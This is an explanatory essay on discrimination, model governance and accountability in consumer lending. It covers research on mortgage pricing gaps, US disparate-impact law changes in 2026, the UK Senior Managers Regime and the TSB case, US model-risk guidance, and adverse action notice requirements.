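In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) tested whether Black and Hispanic borrowers pay more for mortgages when the lender's credit risk is the same. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that guarantee many US mortgages, charge lenders a fee based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Once a lender has paid the fee, it no longer bears the credit risk. Two borrowers in the same cell of the fee table should therefore cost the lender the same, so any difference in their interest rates must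 have another cause. In a 2019 working version, they found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more in interest on loans to buy a house, or about $237 a year on a $300,000 loan. They suggested that lenders might charge more where competition was weak or to people who shopped around less.

That version put the gap at online lenders, which price by algorithm, at about 40% less than at traditional ones. The published paper instead reports similar gaps at both kinds of lender for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, and smaller gaps at online lenders only for some government-insured loans. *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (Bhutta and Hizmo, 2021) challenges the basic finding, using data on both upfront charges and interest rates for government-insured loans. Minority borrowers paid higher rates but bought fewer "points", which are upfront payments that lower the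 rate, and the two differences offset each other. A gap measured from interest rates alone may therefore reflect a choice between two ways of paying rather than discrimination.

Newer tools can treat two otherwise identical applicants differently because of race, even though the tools have no motive. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues gave commercial language models applications based on real mortgage data and varied the applicant's stated race and credit score. Black applicants needed scores about 120 points higher than White applicants to get the same approval rate. Telling the model to use no bias almost eliminated the difference in approvals. The experiment tested 2024 models, and a lender's own system would not normally receive the applicant's race.

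An outcome that looks discriminatory can have an innocent explanation, and checking may require data on many applicants. In November 2019 a software developer complained publicly that the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs issued, had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit although they filed joint tax returns. The complaint prompted the New York State Department of Financial Services to examine data on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state. In its *Report on Apple Card Investigation*, published in March 2021, the department found no unlawful discrimination against women. Spouses who share their money can have different credit histories, for example because one of them was only an additional user on the other's card. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and transparency.

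Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would depend on what fairness requires. If it requires only that the lender judge everyone by the same relevant facts, an accurate uniform score is fair. If it also requires the lender to avoid disadvantages that serve no purpose, somebody has to check whether another model would serve the lender's purpose with a smaller gap between groups. This second standard is the idea behind disparate impact, which does not require equal approval rates.

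### A test with numbers

The usual first measure is the ratio of two groups' approval rates. In 2020 Wells Fargo approved 47% of Black homeowners who completed an application to refinance and 72% of White ones, according to a Bloomberg analysis quoted by Inman, a property news service. The ratio is 47 / 72, or 0.65. Bloomberg found that Wells Fargo's disparity was the widest of any major lender's. Since 1978, US employment regulators have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Analysts have borrowed this "four-fifths rule" for lending, where it has never been a legal limit. The approval rates do not account for differences in applicants' incomes, debts and credit histories, so they justify an investigation but are not conclusive on their own.

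Shareholders, employees and job applicants sued Wells Fargo over its conduct in September 2022. They alleged, among other things, that the board knew the lending algorithm was disproportionately refusing minority borrowers and declined to fix it. The bank settled in 2026 and denies wrongdoing. Inman reports that it has created a three-year, $100 million mortgage assistance programme for disadvantaged communities and will pay $10 million to shareholders. Inman mentions no payment to the loan applicants who were refused, and the settlement does not establish whether the algorithm discriminated.

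The next step is to search for a model that predicts equally well with a smaller gap. Suppose a lender with the same two approval rates earns $1,200 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default. Its developers retrain the model many times, dropping or reweighting variables and adding new data such as rent payments. They use the applicants' group only to measure the results. The table compares the current model with two candidates on the same 5,000 applications. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

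| | Current model | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A (4,000 applicants) | 2,880 (72%) | 2,800 (70%) | 2,720 (68%) |
| Approved in group B (1,000 applicants) | 470 (47%) | 560 (56%) | 610 (61%) |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Ranking accuracy | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Expected defaults | 268 | 269 | 300 |
| Expected profit | $2.09 million | $2.10 million | $1.84 million |

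Model X approves 90 more people in group B at no cost to the lender, so the lender appears to have little business reason to keep the current model. Model Y narrows the gap further but reduces profit by about $254,000, or 12%. Because no calculation can settle whether the lender should accept that loss, a senior person has to decide and should record the reason.

Such a table can mislead in several ways. With 1,000 applicants in group B, chance alone could move the 47% by about three percentage points either way, but with 50 applicants the margin would be about 14 points. If developers try hundreds of models and keep the one with the smallest gap, part of its advantage is probably luck, so they need to check it on applications not used in the search. The default figures for models X and Y also depend partly on guesses about applicants whom the current model refused. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas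 (2025) argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that nobody can define a less discriminatory model by numbers alone, and that the law needs a standard of reasonableness.

A lender may not know which group each applicant belongs to. US mortgage lenders collect applicants' race, but for most other loans federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask. Without that data, analysts estimate the probability that a person belongs to a group from their surname and address. These estimates are often wrong for individuals, and the errors can make the measured gap between groups larger or smaller than the real one.

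### US law since July 2026

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of sex, race, age and several other characteristics. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, included an "effects test" that prohibited practices with a disparate impact unless they met a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice could not reasonably meet as well. The official commentary expressly applied this test to credit scoring. Under it, the hypothetical lender would have had trouble defending its current model once it knew about model X.

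The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which has been responsible for the regulation since 2011, removed the test effective 21 July 2026. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), provides that the Act does not authorise disparate impact claims. Intentional discrimination remains unlawful, including the use of a neutral-looking variable as a stand-in for race. Under the new rule, a lender could probably use the default rate of an applicant's college, the variable disputed in the Earnest settlement, if its staff chose it because it predicts repayment, but choosing it to keep Black applicants out would still be illegal. An investigator therefore needs to know why the lender's staff chose the variable, and the lender's own records may be the only evidence.

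The CFPB's main argument rests on the wording of the Act. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under age discrimination and housing laws that contain phrases about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect". The Act has no such phrase. It forbids discrimination "on the basis of" listed characteristics, and the CFPB reads those words as referring to the lender's intent. The original effects test relied on congressional committee reports, which the CFPB argues cannot override the text.

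In his executive order of April 2025, quoted in Mondaq's *NYDFS Says Disparate Impact Remains In Effect*, President Trump also argues on principle that the threat of liability all but forces businesses to consider race and "engage in racial balancing", contrary to the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The concern has some force, because a lender that fears a lawsuit over its ratio might adjust approvals until the ratio looks safe. But the effects test never made a ratio unlawful by itself, and the lender could defend any gap that it needed for a legitimate purpose and could not reasonably avoid. A search that considers race only when comparing finished models also differs considerably from a quota, though critics could reply that race still influences which model the lender picks.

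Opponents sued on 27 May 2026 in the federal court in Washington, DC. Two of the plaintiffs, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, are non-profit groups. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) describes the others, BLDS and SolasAI, as companies that provide statistical analysis and software for detecting bias in models. These companies know the tests well and also stand to lose business if lenders stop running them. The plaintiffs answer the textual argument by noting that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs*. Their answer is weaker because the employment provision the Court was interpreting also contained the words "otherwise adversely affect".

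Their argument from history is stronger. When Congress rewrote the credit statute in 1976, the Senate committee wrote in its report that courts and agencies could look at effects, and it named *Griggs* as a guide. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) adds that federal agencies jointly accepted disparate impact claims in 1994 and that Congress amended the Act several times without ruling them out. The lawsuit also challenges the procedure, including a comment period of only 32 days that drew some 64,500 comments.

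Courts owe the CFPB's reading no deference, and they have not settled whether the Act allows such claims. Husch Blackwell notes that one federal appeals court has assumed it does and another has declined to decide. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, so it is in force. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), Ballard Spahr's blog, reports that written arguments run until 12 January 2027 and expects an appeal whoever wins. It says the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, by the center's Rouzer (2026), announced a second lawsuit, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group. The center and the Legal Defense Fund represent them.

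Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction as the CFPB. The Federal Trade Commission announced on 7 August that it would no longer bring disparate impact claims under any statute, according to Mondaq's *FTC v. Illinois*. Mortgages are the main exception. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, and only the Court or Congress can undo that. The housing department has nonetheless proposed to repeal its own disparate impact rule. A Black homeowner refused a mortgage can therefore still bring a federal disparate impact claim, but someone refused a car loan, as Amira was, would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading or rely on state law.

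Illinois has gone furthest in the other direction with its *Civil Rights Safeguard Act*, which became law on 31 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act covers financial institutions that make loans and anyone who offers credit cards to the public in the state. It prohibits lending criteria that have a discriminatory effect unless they are necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest" and no practice with a less discriminatory effect could serve that interest.

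Consumer Finance Monitor's *Illinois Enacts Disparate Impact Standard for Credit Decisions* (2026) interprets this as requiring the lender to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. That inference is plausible, but the lending provisions do not say who has the burden of proof. The Act's employment provision expressly puts it on the person complaining, which suggests that the legislature wanted something different for lenders. The blog also notes that the Act does not expressly require the alternative to be reasonable or cost-effective. For the invented lender, model X would make the current model very hard to defend. A court would have to decide whether model Y, at a cost of $254,000, also "serves" the lender's interest.

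Other states keep the test through older laws. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders in April 2026 that credit decisions with a disparate impact may break state law. National Law Review's *Fourteen States Remind Employers* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, Massachusetts and Illinois, issued joint guidance on 17 September that such claims remain enforceable. Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026) reports that California will examine certain state-chartered banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders for discrimination in mortgage lending, generally at least once every four years. The CFPB accepts that lenders remain liable under these state laws, but the executive order told officials to examine whether federal law overrides them.

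The change in federal law also affects whether lenders run the tests. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), another law firm's note, predicts that some lenders outside the mortgage market will test less, partly because plaintiffs could use the results against them. Some of those plaintiffs might come from the group whose approval rate fell when the lender changed models. In the table, 80 fewer people in group A get a loan under model X. Lenders do risk scrutiny from both sides. Wells Fargo settled claims that it had neglected minority borrowers, and the federal housing department is now investigating the bank over programmes meant to help households of colour buy homes, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (2026).

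Venable and Husch Blackwell advise lenders to keep monitoring outcomes, and the CFPB has signalled that lenders may do so. A lender that doesn't test would have little evidence to offer in Illinois, where it may have to prove that no model like X exists.

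## Naming the person who answers for the model

A good decision record names the person responsible for each choice inside a model. In the invented lender's record, that person is Dana Whitlock for the $6,000 estimate of the loss on a default. She can defend that figure but not the whole refusal, and nobody would ask her whether the lender should switch to a model that approves more people from a disadvantaged group. Someone also has to answer for the model as a whole, but large firms divide their work in ways that make that person hard to find.

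### Why responsibility disperses

In "Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands" (1980), the American political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in such different ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. He found two common answers inadequate. Blaming only the person at the top often means blaming someone who had little control over events, and "taking responsibility" can become a ritual without consequences. If everyone shares the blame, nobody in particular has to explain anything. Thompson preferred to ask whether each official's act or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether the official acted under compulsion or in ignorance, which does not excuse an official who should have known better.

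Everyone involved in refusing Amira credit has an excuse. The developer built the model the credit department ordered. The validator tested the version the developer gave her, the credit director relied on her report, and the branch adviser could only read out the result. Each excuse is at least partly true. By Thompson's tests, the adviser's excuse is good because he neither knew the reasons nor had a choice. The credit director's excuse is weak if he never asked what the validator had left untested.

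In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, describes a related problem that he calls an accountability sink. A firm hands a decision to a rule or system. The employee whom the customer can reach cannot change the decision, and the people who wrote the rule never hear the complaint. In one of his examples, from 1999, airline staff at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport put 440 ground squirrels through a shredder because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following a policy, and the people who wrote it had presumably not considered live squirrels. Davies concludes that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

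A scoring model can easily become a sink of this kind. Amira's complaint goes to a call centre, while the credit team watches default rates, which don't include applicants who would have repaid but never got a loan.

According to Lewis Silkin, 84% of firms in the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA reported having an accountable person for their AI framework, but most also reported three or more accountable people or bodies. Having several is no problem if each answers for something different, but if three people all answer for "AI governance", each may assume that another has looked at the credit denials.

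### Assigning the roles

If Davies is right, a lender should first find out who can stop a model, and then decide whose name to put beside it. The chart below is for the car-loan model at Amira's bank. One of the model's inputs is a score bought from a credit bureau.

| Role | Person | Must know | Signs | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Helen Marsh, head of car loans | What the model decides, and for how many people | The statement of purpose | Use of the model in car loans |
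| Model owner | Sunil Rao, credit analytics | How the model works, its weaknesses, this week's results | The documentation and weekly report | Automatic refusals, the same day |
| Owner of the bought score | Leo Baines, credit data | Which version is live, what the bureau tested, what it withholds | Acceptance of each new version | Use of the score |
| Validator | Beth Okafor, model validation | Enough to reproduce the main results and attack the assumptions | The validation report, with any conditions | Release of a new version |
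| Approver | Martin Doyle, chief credit officer | The validator's findings and the alternatives that developers rejected | Approval, for 12 months at most | Use after a missed condition |
| Senior manager | Fiona Grant, managing director of retail lending | Who holds the other roles, overdue conditions, complaints and reversals | Her statement of responsibilities | Any model in retail lending |

The bank should fill in the business owner's row first, because the model serves her purpose. Marsh decides that software may refuse car loans automatically. If a colleague later wants the same model to set credit-card limits, that is a new purpose and needs a new signature.

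Rao should not judge the model, even though he probably understands it better than anyone else. Okafor judges it instead, and she reports to the chief risk officer, not to anyone whose bonus depends on the number of loans. She can attach conditions to her report, such as testing the model on applicants with short credit records by a given date. Doyle must enforce these conditions or record why he waived them. His approval expires, so he has to look at the model again within a year.

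Grant needs less technical knowledge than the others, but she needs enough to notice when one of them is not doing their job. If customers challenged 90 refusals last quarter and underwriters reversed 40, she should ask why before a regulator does.

A lender with 20 employees cannot assign a different person to each of the six roles. It could have one person serve as both business owner and senior manager, and hire an outside validator. The person who built the model should not sign the validation report.

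To test the chart, suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications a week and refuses 28% of them. One Monday the bureau releases a new version of its score, which adds 1.5 percentage points to every applicant's estimated chance of default, although nobody's circumstances have changed. Until then, 60 applicants a week had estimates between 10.5% and 12%, and the bank sent them to an underwriter. Applicants like these now get estimates above 12%, so the bank refuses them automatically and its refusal rate rises to 34%. Amira, at 13%, could be one of them. A week earlier her estimate would have been 11.5%, and an underwriter would have read her application.

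Baines should have tested the new version before he accepted it. If he did not, Rao will see the six-point jump in his weekly figures and can suspend automatic refusals that day. Underwriters then review the 340 people whom the model would refuse each week. At 20 minutes each, the reviews take about 113 hours, or three underwriters working full time. If the bank has no underwriters to spare, Rao has the authority to stop the model but cannot use it in practice, and Grant has to find the staff or answer for not having them.

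### The UK Senior Managers Regime

In the UK, the law can make Grant personally liable. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and later extended to insurers and most other FCA-authorised firms. The FCA shares enforcement with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety and soundness of banks and insurers.

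A person needs a regulator's approval before taking up one of the designated senior roles. The application includes a statement of responsibilities setting out what the person will be in charge of. Banks must also keep a map of how these statements fit together, so that an activity nobody is responsible for shows up as a gap.

No designated role covers AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the FCA and PRA have maintained that they do not need one, and expects the focus in many firms to fall on the Chief Operations function, which normally includes technology. That would be a poor choice for a credit model, because Amira wants to know why the bank refuses people like her. A chief operating officer can establish whether the software ran correctly, but the head of lending is better placed to answer her question. The bank could avoid the argument by explicitly including automated lending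 decisions in Grant's statement.

The statement matters because of the duty of responsibility, which lets a regulator act against a senior manager if it can show four things:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The person was a senior manager at the time.
3. The person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
4. The person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

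An earlier version of the law would have presumed senior managers responsible unless they proved that they had taken reasonable steps. Parliament dropped the presumption before it came into force, so the regulator has to prove that a manager failed to take those steps.

What counts as reasonable depends on the role and on what the person knew or should have known at the time. The FCA promises not to judge with hindsight. Senior managers may delegate, but they must choose a suitable person and supervise the work. If they fail, a regulator can fine them without limit, publicly censure them, restrict or suspend their approval, or ban them from the industry. The FCA's rules forbid the firm from paying the fine or insuring against it.

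No senior manager appears to have been punished in a published UK case over a credit, pricing or fraud model. The nearest precedent concerns an IT system. TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new platform over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed, all 550 branches were disrupted, and some problems lasted for months. In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer.

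According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca's statement of responsibilities put him in charge of the bank's information technology and the design and management of the migration. He shared responsibility for the outsourcing rules with another senior manager, but his share included the main supplier, SABIS, an IT company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, Sabadell.

On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter relied on confirmations that SABIS had received or expected from its own suppliers. The suppliers' statements contained caveats, and the PRA considered the confirmations partly expressions of good intention rather than fact. Abarca then attested, in a single paragraph of the memorandum recommending the move, that SABIS was ready and that TSB could rely on its letter. He did not attach the letter,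 and the board's papers did not include it. The PRA also found that he had not ensured a formal reassessment of SABIS after problems with the services that went live early.

The PRA concluded that this fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his position. It found that he had breached its conduct rule for senior managers, which has a reasonable-steps test similar to the one in the duty of responsibility. It fined him £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because he settled. The PRA and FCA had already fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022, according to the Bank of England.

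A similar case could arise with a bought score. Suppose Grant lets Baines accept a letter in which the bureau expresses confidence in its new version, and neither of them asks what the bureau tested or on whom. A regulator could make much the same criticism of Grant. But TSB's failure was obvious within hours, whereas a faulty credit model produces thousands of separate refusals that all look ordinary. The regulator would have to notice the pattern and prove that the bank had broken a rule before it could use the duty of responsibility against Grant.

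### How much checking is enough

A senior manager who wants to comply needs to know how much she has to check. Few people in the industry seem to have thought this question pressing in 2023. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023) reports that respondents to a discussion paper considered existing governance structures, including the Regime, sufficient for the risks of AI.

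Parliament's Treasury Committee disagreed. Its report *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, criticised the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA for waiting to see what would happen while consumers and the financial system were exposed to serious harm. The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 explaining who is accountable when AI causes harm and what level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers. Assurance here means evidence that a system works as intended and that its controls are effective.

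The FCA's own review, led by Sheldon Mills, followed in July 2026 and examined how AI could reshape retail financial services by 2030. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA is implementing six of the review's seven recommendations through existing work on testing, assurance and monitoring, without further consultation. The FCA also plans a framework for AI agents covering delegated authority and accountability. In October its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee that the priority was to make full use of its existing powers, according to The Legal 500.

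The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October. National Law Review reports that the good examples include senior managers taking reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, and seeking information and expertise when needed. The FCA also praised firms that kept human oversight meaningful and made clear how staff should escalate problems. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that a firm should be able to explain who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for its use. At Amira's bank, these people would be Rao and Grant.

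This only partly answers the committee's question. According to National Law Review, Mondaq and The Paypers, the FCA repeats the reasonable steps test without setting a level of assurance, and Mondaq notes that the text creates no new expectations. Grant still cannot tell whether she may rely on Okafor's report or must commission a second opinion, or how often she should review outcomes for different groups of customers. The examples do set a rough minimum. The FCA criticised firms that relied on suppliers' assurances without testing them, so a senior manager who does the same would find it hard to claim later that criticism was unexpected.

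The FCA has a reasonable argument for not specifying how much checking each model or tool needs. A credit model that decides 50,000 applications a year needs more checking than a tool that drafts internal emails, and a fixed list would tempt firms to do only the checks on it. The FCA could still publish worked examples that show what a senior manager asked about a particular model, what evidence she received and why it was enough. It says it will update the material, so it may add such examples later.

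Large banks already have more guidance. The PRA's *Model Risk Management Principles for Banks*, in force since May 2024, call for a senior manager with overall responsibility for how the bank manages its models, and describe independent validation in some detail. But the principles apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold, which excludes most small lenders and all insurers and brokers.

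### Model risk guidance in the United States

American regulators have issued detailed advice on checking models but have no equivalent of the statement of responsibilities. They can still punish individuals, as the OCC did in 2023 when it fined Carrie Tolstedt, a former head of retail banking at Wells Fargo, $17 million over the bank's sales practices. But investigators in such a case have to reconstruct who was responsible for what, because no regulator required the bank to file that information in advance.

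For 15 years the main text was SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and OCC issued in 2011. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are objective and can get changes made. The guidance that the three banking agencies issued on 17 April 2026, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, keeps this idea. The Federal Reserve says challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. Okafor would lack that standing if Marsh could overrule her whenever a validation delayed a product launch.

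SR 26-2 also keeps the components of validation from SR 11-7. Validators assess whether a model's design makes sense, compare its predictions with what later happened, and check that someone keeps monitoring it. But SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, whereas SR 26-2 lets the bank decide the timing. The agencies now also emphasise that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its departments. That is sensible, but a bank could use it to justify putting validators under the manager whose models they test.

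SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences" from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. SR 26-2 defines it as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" associated with models. The change matters to customers because a bank may lose very little by refusing creditworthy people, each of whom represents only a small missed profit. A validator who works strictly from the new definition could rate a model that refuses them as low risk. Fair-lending law still applies to the model, but the validator may see that as the compliance department's responsibility.

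The new guidance also covers fewer banks and fewer systems. SR 11-7 applied to every bank the Federal Reserve supervised, with allowance for size. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller ones only if they rely heavily on models or do unusual business. It excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider both new and changing quickly. A conventional machine-learned credit score is still covered, but a language model that summarises Amira's application for an underwriter is not, although a misleading summary could lead the underwriter to deny her the loan. The agencies leave each bank to decide, through its own governance, what controls such tools need.

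Such an exclusion could leave out a large share of firms' AI systems. In the UK survey of 2026, generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin.

SR 11-7 was never law, but examiners used it to criticise banks, and many bankers treated it as compulsory. SR 26-2 is expressly non-binding, and examiners cannot use it in the same way. The agencies can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The change probably weakens the position of someone with Okafor's job at an American bank. She could once tell a reluctant head of lending that the examiners would ask for the test, but now she may have to persuade him that it is worth doing.

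### Contracts with suppliers

Checking a model is harder when another company built it, because the senior manager has to depend more on what the supplier tells her. In the 2026 UK survey, suppliers provided 39% of reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material, according to Lewis Silkin. The American agencies acknowledge that a supplier may withhold its code, data or methods. They still describe it as sound practice for a bank to understand how the supplier designed the model, what data the supplier used and how well the model performs, and to keep comparing the model's predictions with outcomes.

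Baines can do this only if the contract allows it. Lewis Silkin says firms now concentrate on terms including audit rights, transparency about training data and limitations, and the handling of model updates. For the bureau score, an audit right should at least allow the bank to read the bureau's validation reports, run the score on its own past applicants and share the results with its regulator. It should also cover the companies the bureau relies on, because at TSB some of the weakest assurances came from the supplier's suppliers.

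Advance notice of changes would have prevented the bad week in the invented example. If the bureau had to give 30 days' notice and provide the new version for testing, Baines could run both versions on the previous month's 4,000 applications and see that about 240 people would move from underwriter review to automatic refusal. The bank could then recalibrate its model before the new version went live. The contract should also keep the old version available for some months so the bank can return to it. According to National Law Review, the FCA found one firm that had to redesign a product because the underlying model had been retired.

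Contracts also divide the cost of mistakes, usually in the supplier's favour. Suppose the bank pays the bureau 40p a score, or £20,800 a year for 52,000 applications, and the contract caps the bureau's liability at one year's fees. If nobody notices the fault for six weeks, 360 people lose the chance of an underwriter's decision. Compensating each of them with £200 would cost £72,000, and the bank could recover less than a third of that. Even a contract without a cap would only move money between the two companies. The bureau has no duty under the contract to explain anything to Amira, and the regulator will direct its questions to Grant.

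A small lender may be unable to get any of these terms. Lewis Silkin reports that the three largest suppliers of access to AI models account for 54% of such relationships in the survey, and the three largest cloud and computing companies for 79%. Only a minority of firms had tested their plans for leaving a supplier. Since 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, which gives the regulators direct powers over it. It had designated none when the Treasury Committee reported in January 2026, and the committee pressed it to start by the end of the year. Until a lender can inspect or test a score, it could use the score to approve applicants but send every refusal that depends on it to an underwriter.

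### Paperwork and scapegoats

Critics of personal liability expect it to produce paperwork. A senior manager who may have to prove that she took reasonable steps has an incentive to collect signatures, and each person who signs has an incentive to rely on the signature of the person below them. According to Lewis Silkin, more than half of the firms in the 2024 survey reported nine or more governance frameworks, controls or processes for their uses of AI. The number alone doesn't show whether this reflects careful or defensive work.

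Suppliers gave written confirmations to SABIS, SABIS gave one to TSB, and Abarca gave an attestation to his colleagues. The PRA penalised Abarca largely because he had relied on these assurances without testing them, so his own attestation did little to protect him. Executives should conclude from the case that asking a supplier a difficult question is more useful than obtaining another certificate, though a nervous executive might instead commission a consultant's report for the file.

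It is uncertain whether liability improves conduct on balance. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation of the Regime, a large majority of surveyed firms reported a positive effect on behaviour. But those firms were answering their supervisor, and the evaluation did not compare them with similar firms outside the Regime.

The worry about scapegoats is more serious. A firm might be tempted to blame one executive so that everyone else can carry on as before, or to blame someone further down, such as the underwriter who clicked "confirm". Abarca appears to be the only person either regulator has fined over the migration, although the project had several senior executives and a board above it, and a law firm's independent review in 2019 had also criticised the board. The PRA acknowledged that Abarca was instrumental in an earlier decision to postpone the move.

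Davies's rule helps tell a scapegoat from someone who deserves the sanction. Abarca could have questioned the letter, reassessed SABIS or put the caveats before the board, and the PRA's case rests on his failure to do so. Punishing Rao for a faulty model would be unfair if he had no authority to suspend it. The last column of the chart therefore protects employees as well as customers. Suppose Grant asks the board for two more validators because the conditions in Okafor's reports are months overdue, and the board refuses to pay. If she has the request and the refusal in writing, the board has to explain what happens next.

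## Giving the real reasons for a credit denial

Fiona Grant may answer for the car-loan model inside her bank, but that does little for Amira unless somebody tells her why the bank turned her down. American lenders have had to give applicants specific reasons for a denial since 1976, when Congress added the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the CFPB (2024), the duty is meant to make discrimination easier to prevent and detect, because lenders have to explain their decisions, and to let applicants improve their finances or correct a lender's mistake.

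Sometimes a reason serves only one of these purposes. Earnest, for example, once used the default rate at an applicant's college in its scoring. An applicant can't change that rate, but learning that it counted against her could alert her to discrimination.

### What the notice must contain

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, gives a lender 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision once it has all the information it normally uses. An adverse action notice must be in writing, identify the lender and the federal agency that supervises it, state the action taken, and include a short statement of the law against discrimination. The lender must also either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the lender has 30 days to reply.

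The rules let a lender keep an applicant waiting a long time. If her application is complete on 1 June, the lender may send the notice as late as 1 July. If she asks for the reasons on 30 August, the lender has until 29 September to supply them. The rules are looser for a lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year, which may give both the notice and the reasons orally. They are also looser when the applicant is a business with revenue above $1 million, which gets written reasons only if it requests them in writing.

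The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't just cite its internal policy or tell the applicant that her score was too low. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must include a principal factor, such as the age of a car, even if it would puzzle the applicant. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor mattered. It may write "length of residence" without telling her that two years was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

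The reasons also depend on the stage at which the lender refused the application. In the invented decision record, Tom Hale's rule refuses anyone with a bankruptcy in the past 12 months, so a notice to such an applicant must name the bankruptcy. If the lender refused the application on the score alone, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the score was borderline and an underwriter then refused the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the underwriter's assessment. The employee or program that writes the notice therefore needs the application file, because the final score does not show at which stage the lender refused the application.

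The Fair Credit Reporting Act imposes separate duties when a lender relies on a credit bureau's report. According to the Federal Reserve, the lender must disclose the credit score it used, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered the score. The limit rises to five if one of the factors is the number of recent inquiries (lenders' checks on the applicant's file). The applicant also learns which bureau supplied the report, and can get a free copy and dispute any errors.

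An applicant may therefore receive two lists that look alike, one giving the factors behind the bureau's score and the other giving the lender's reasons for refusing her. For example, the bureau may have lowered her score because of high card balances, while the lender refused her because she had just changed jobs. If the lender sends only the bureau's list, it violates the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and she may spend a year paying off her cards without addressing the reason she was refused.

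### The two withdrawn circulars

Some lenders that adopted machine-learned models found it hard to identify their own reasons for denying credit. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders still had to give reasons when their algorithms were too complex for them to identify the specific reasons accurately, and that their choice to use such a model did not excuse them.

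In Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023, the CFPB warned lenders that ticking the nearest item on a checklist was not enough if the real reason was missing. The best-known sample notice in Regulation B lists 23 common reasons, followed by "other", and many lenders' software picks from a list like this. If a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough, even if the lender thought that her profession predicted her income. If a customer lost a credit line because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough either, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop.

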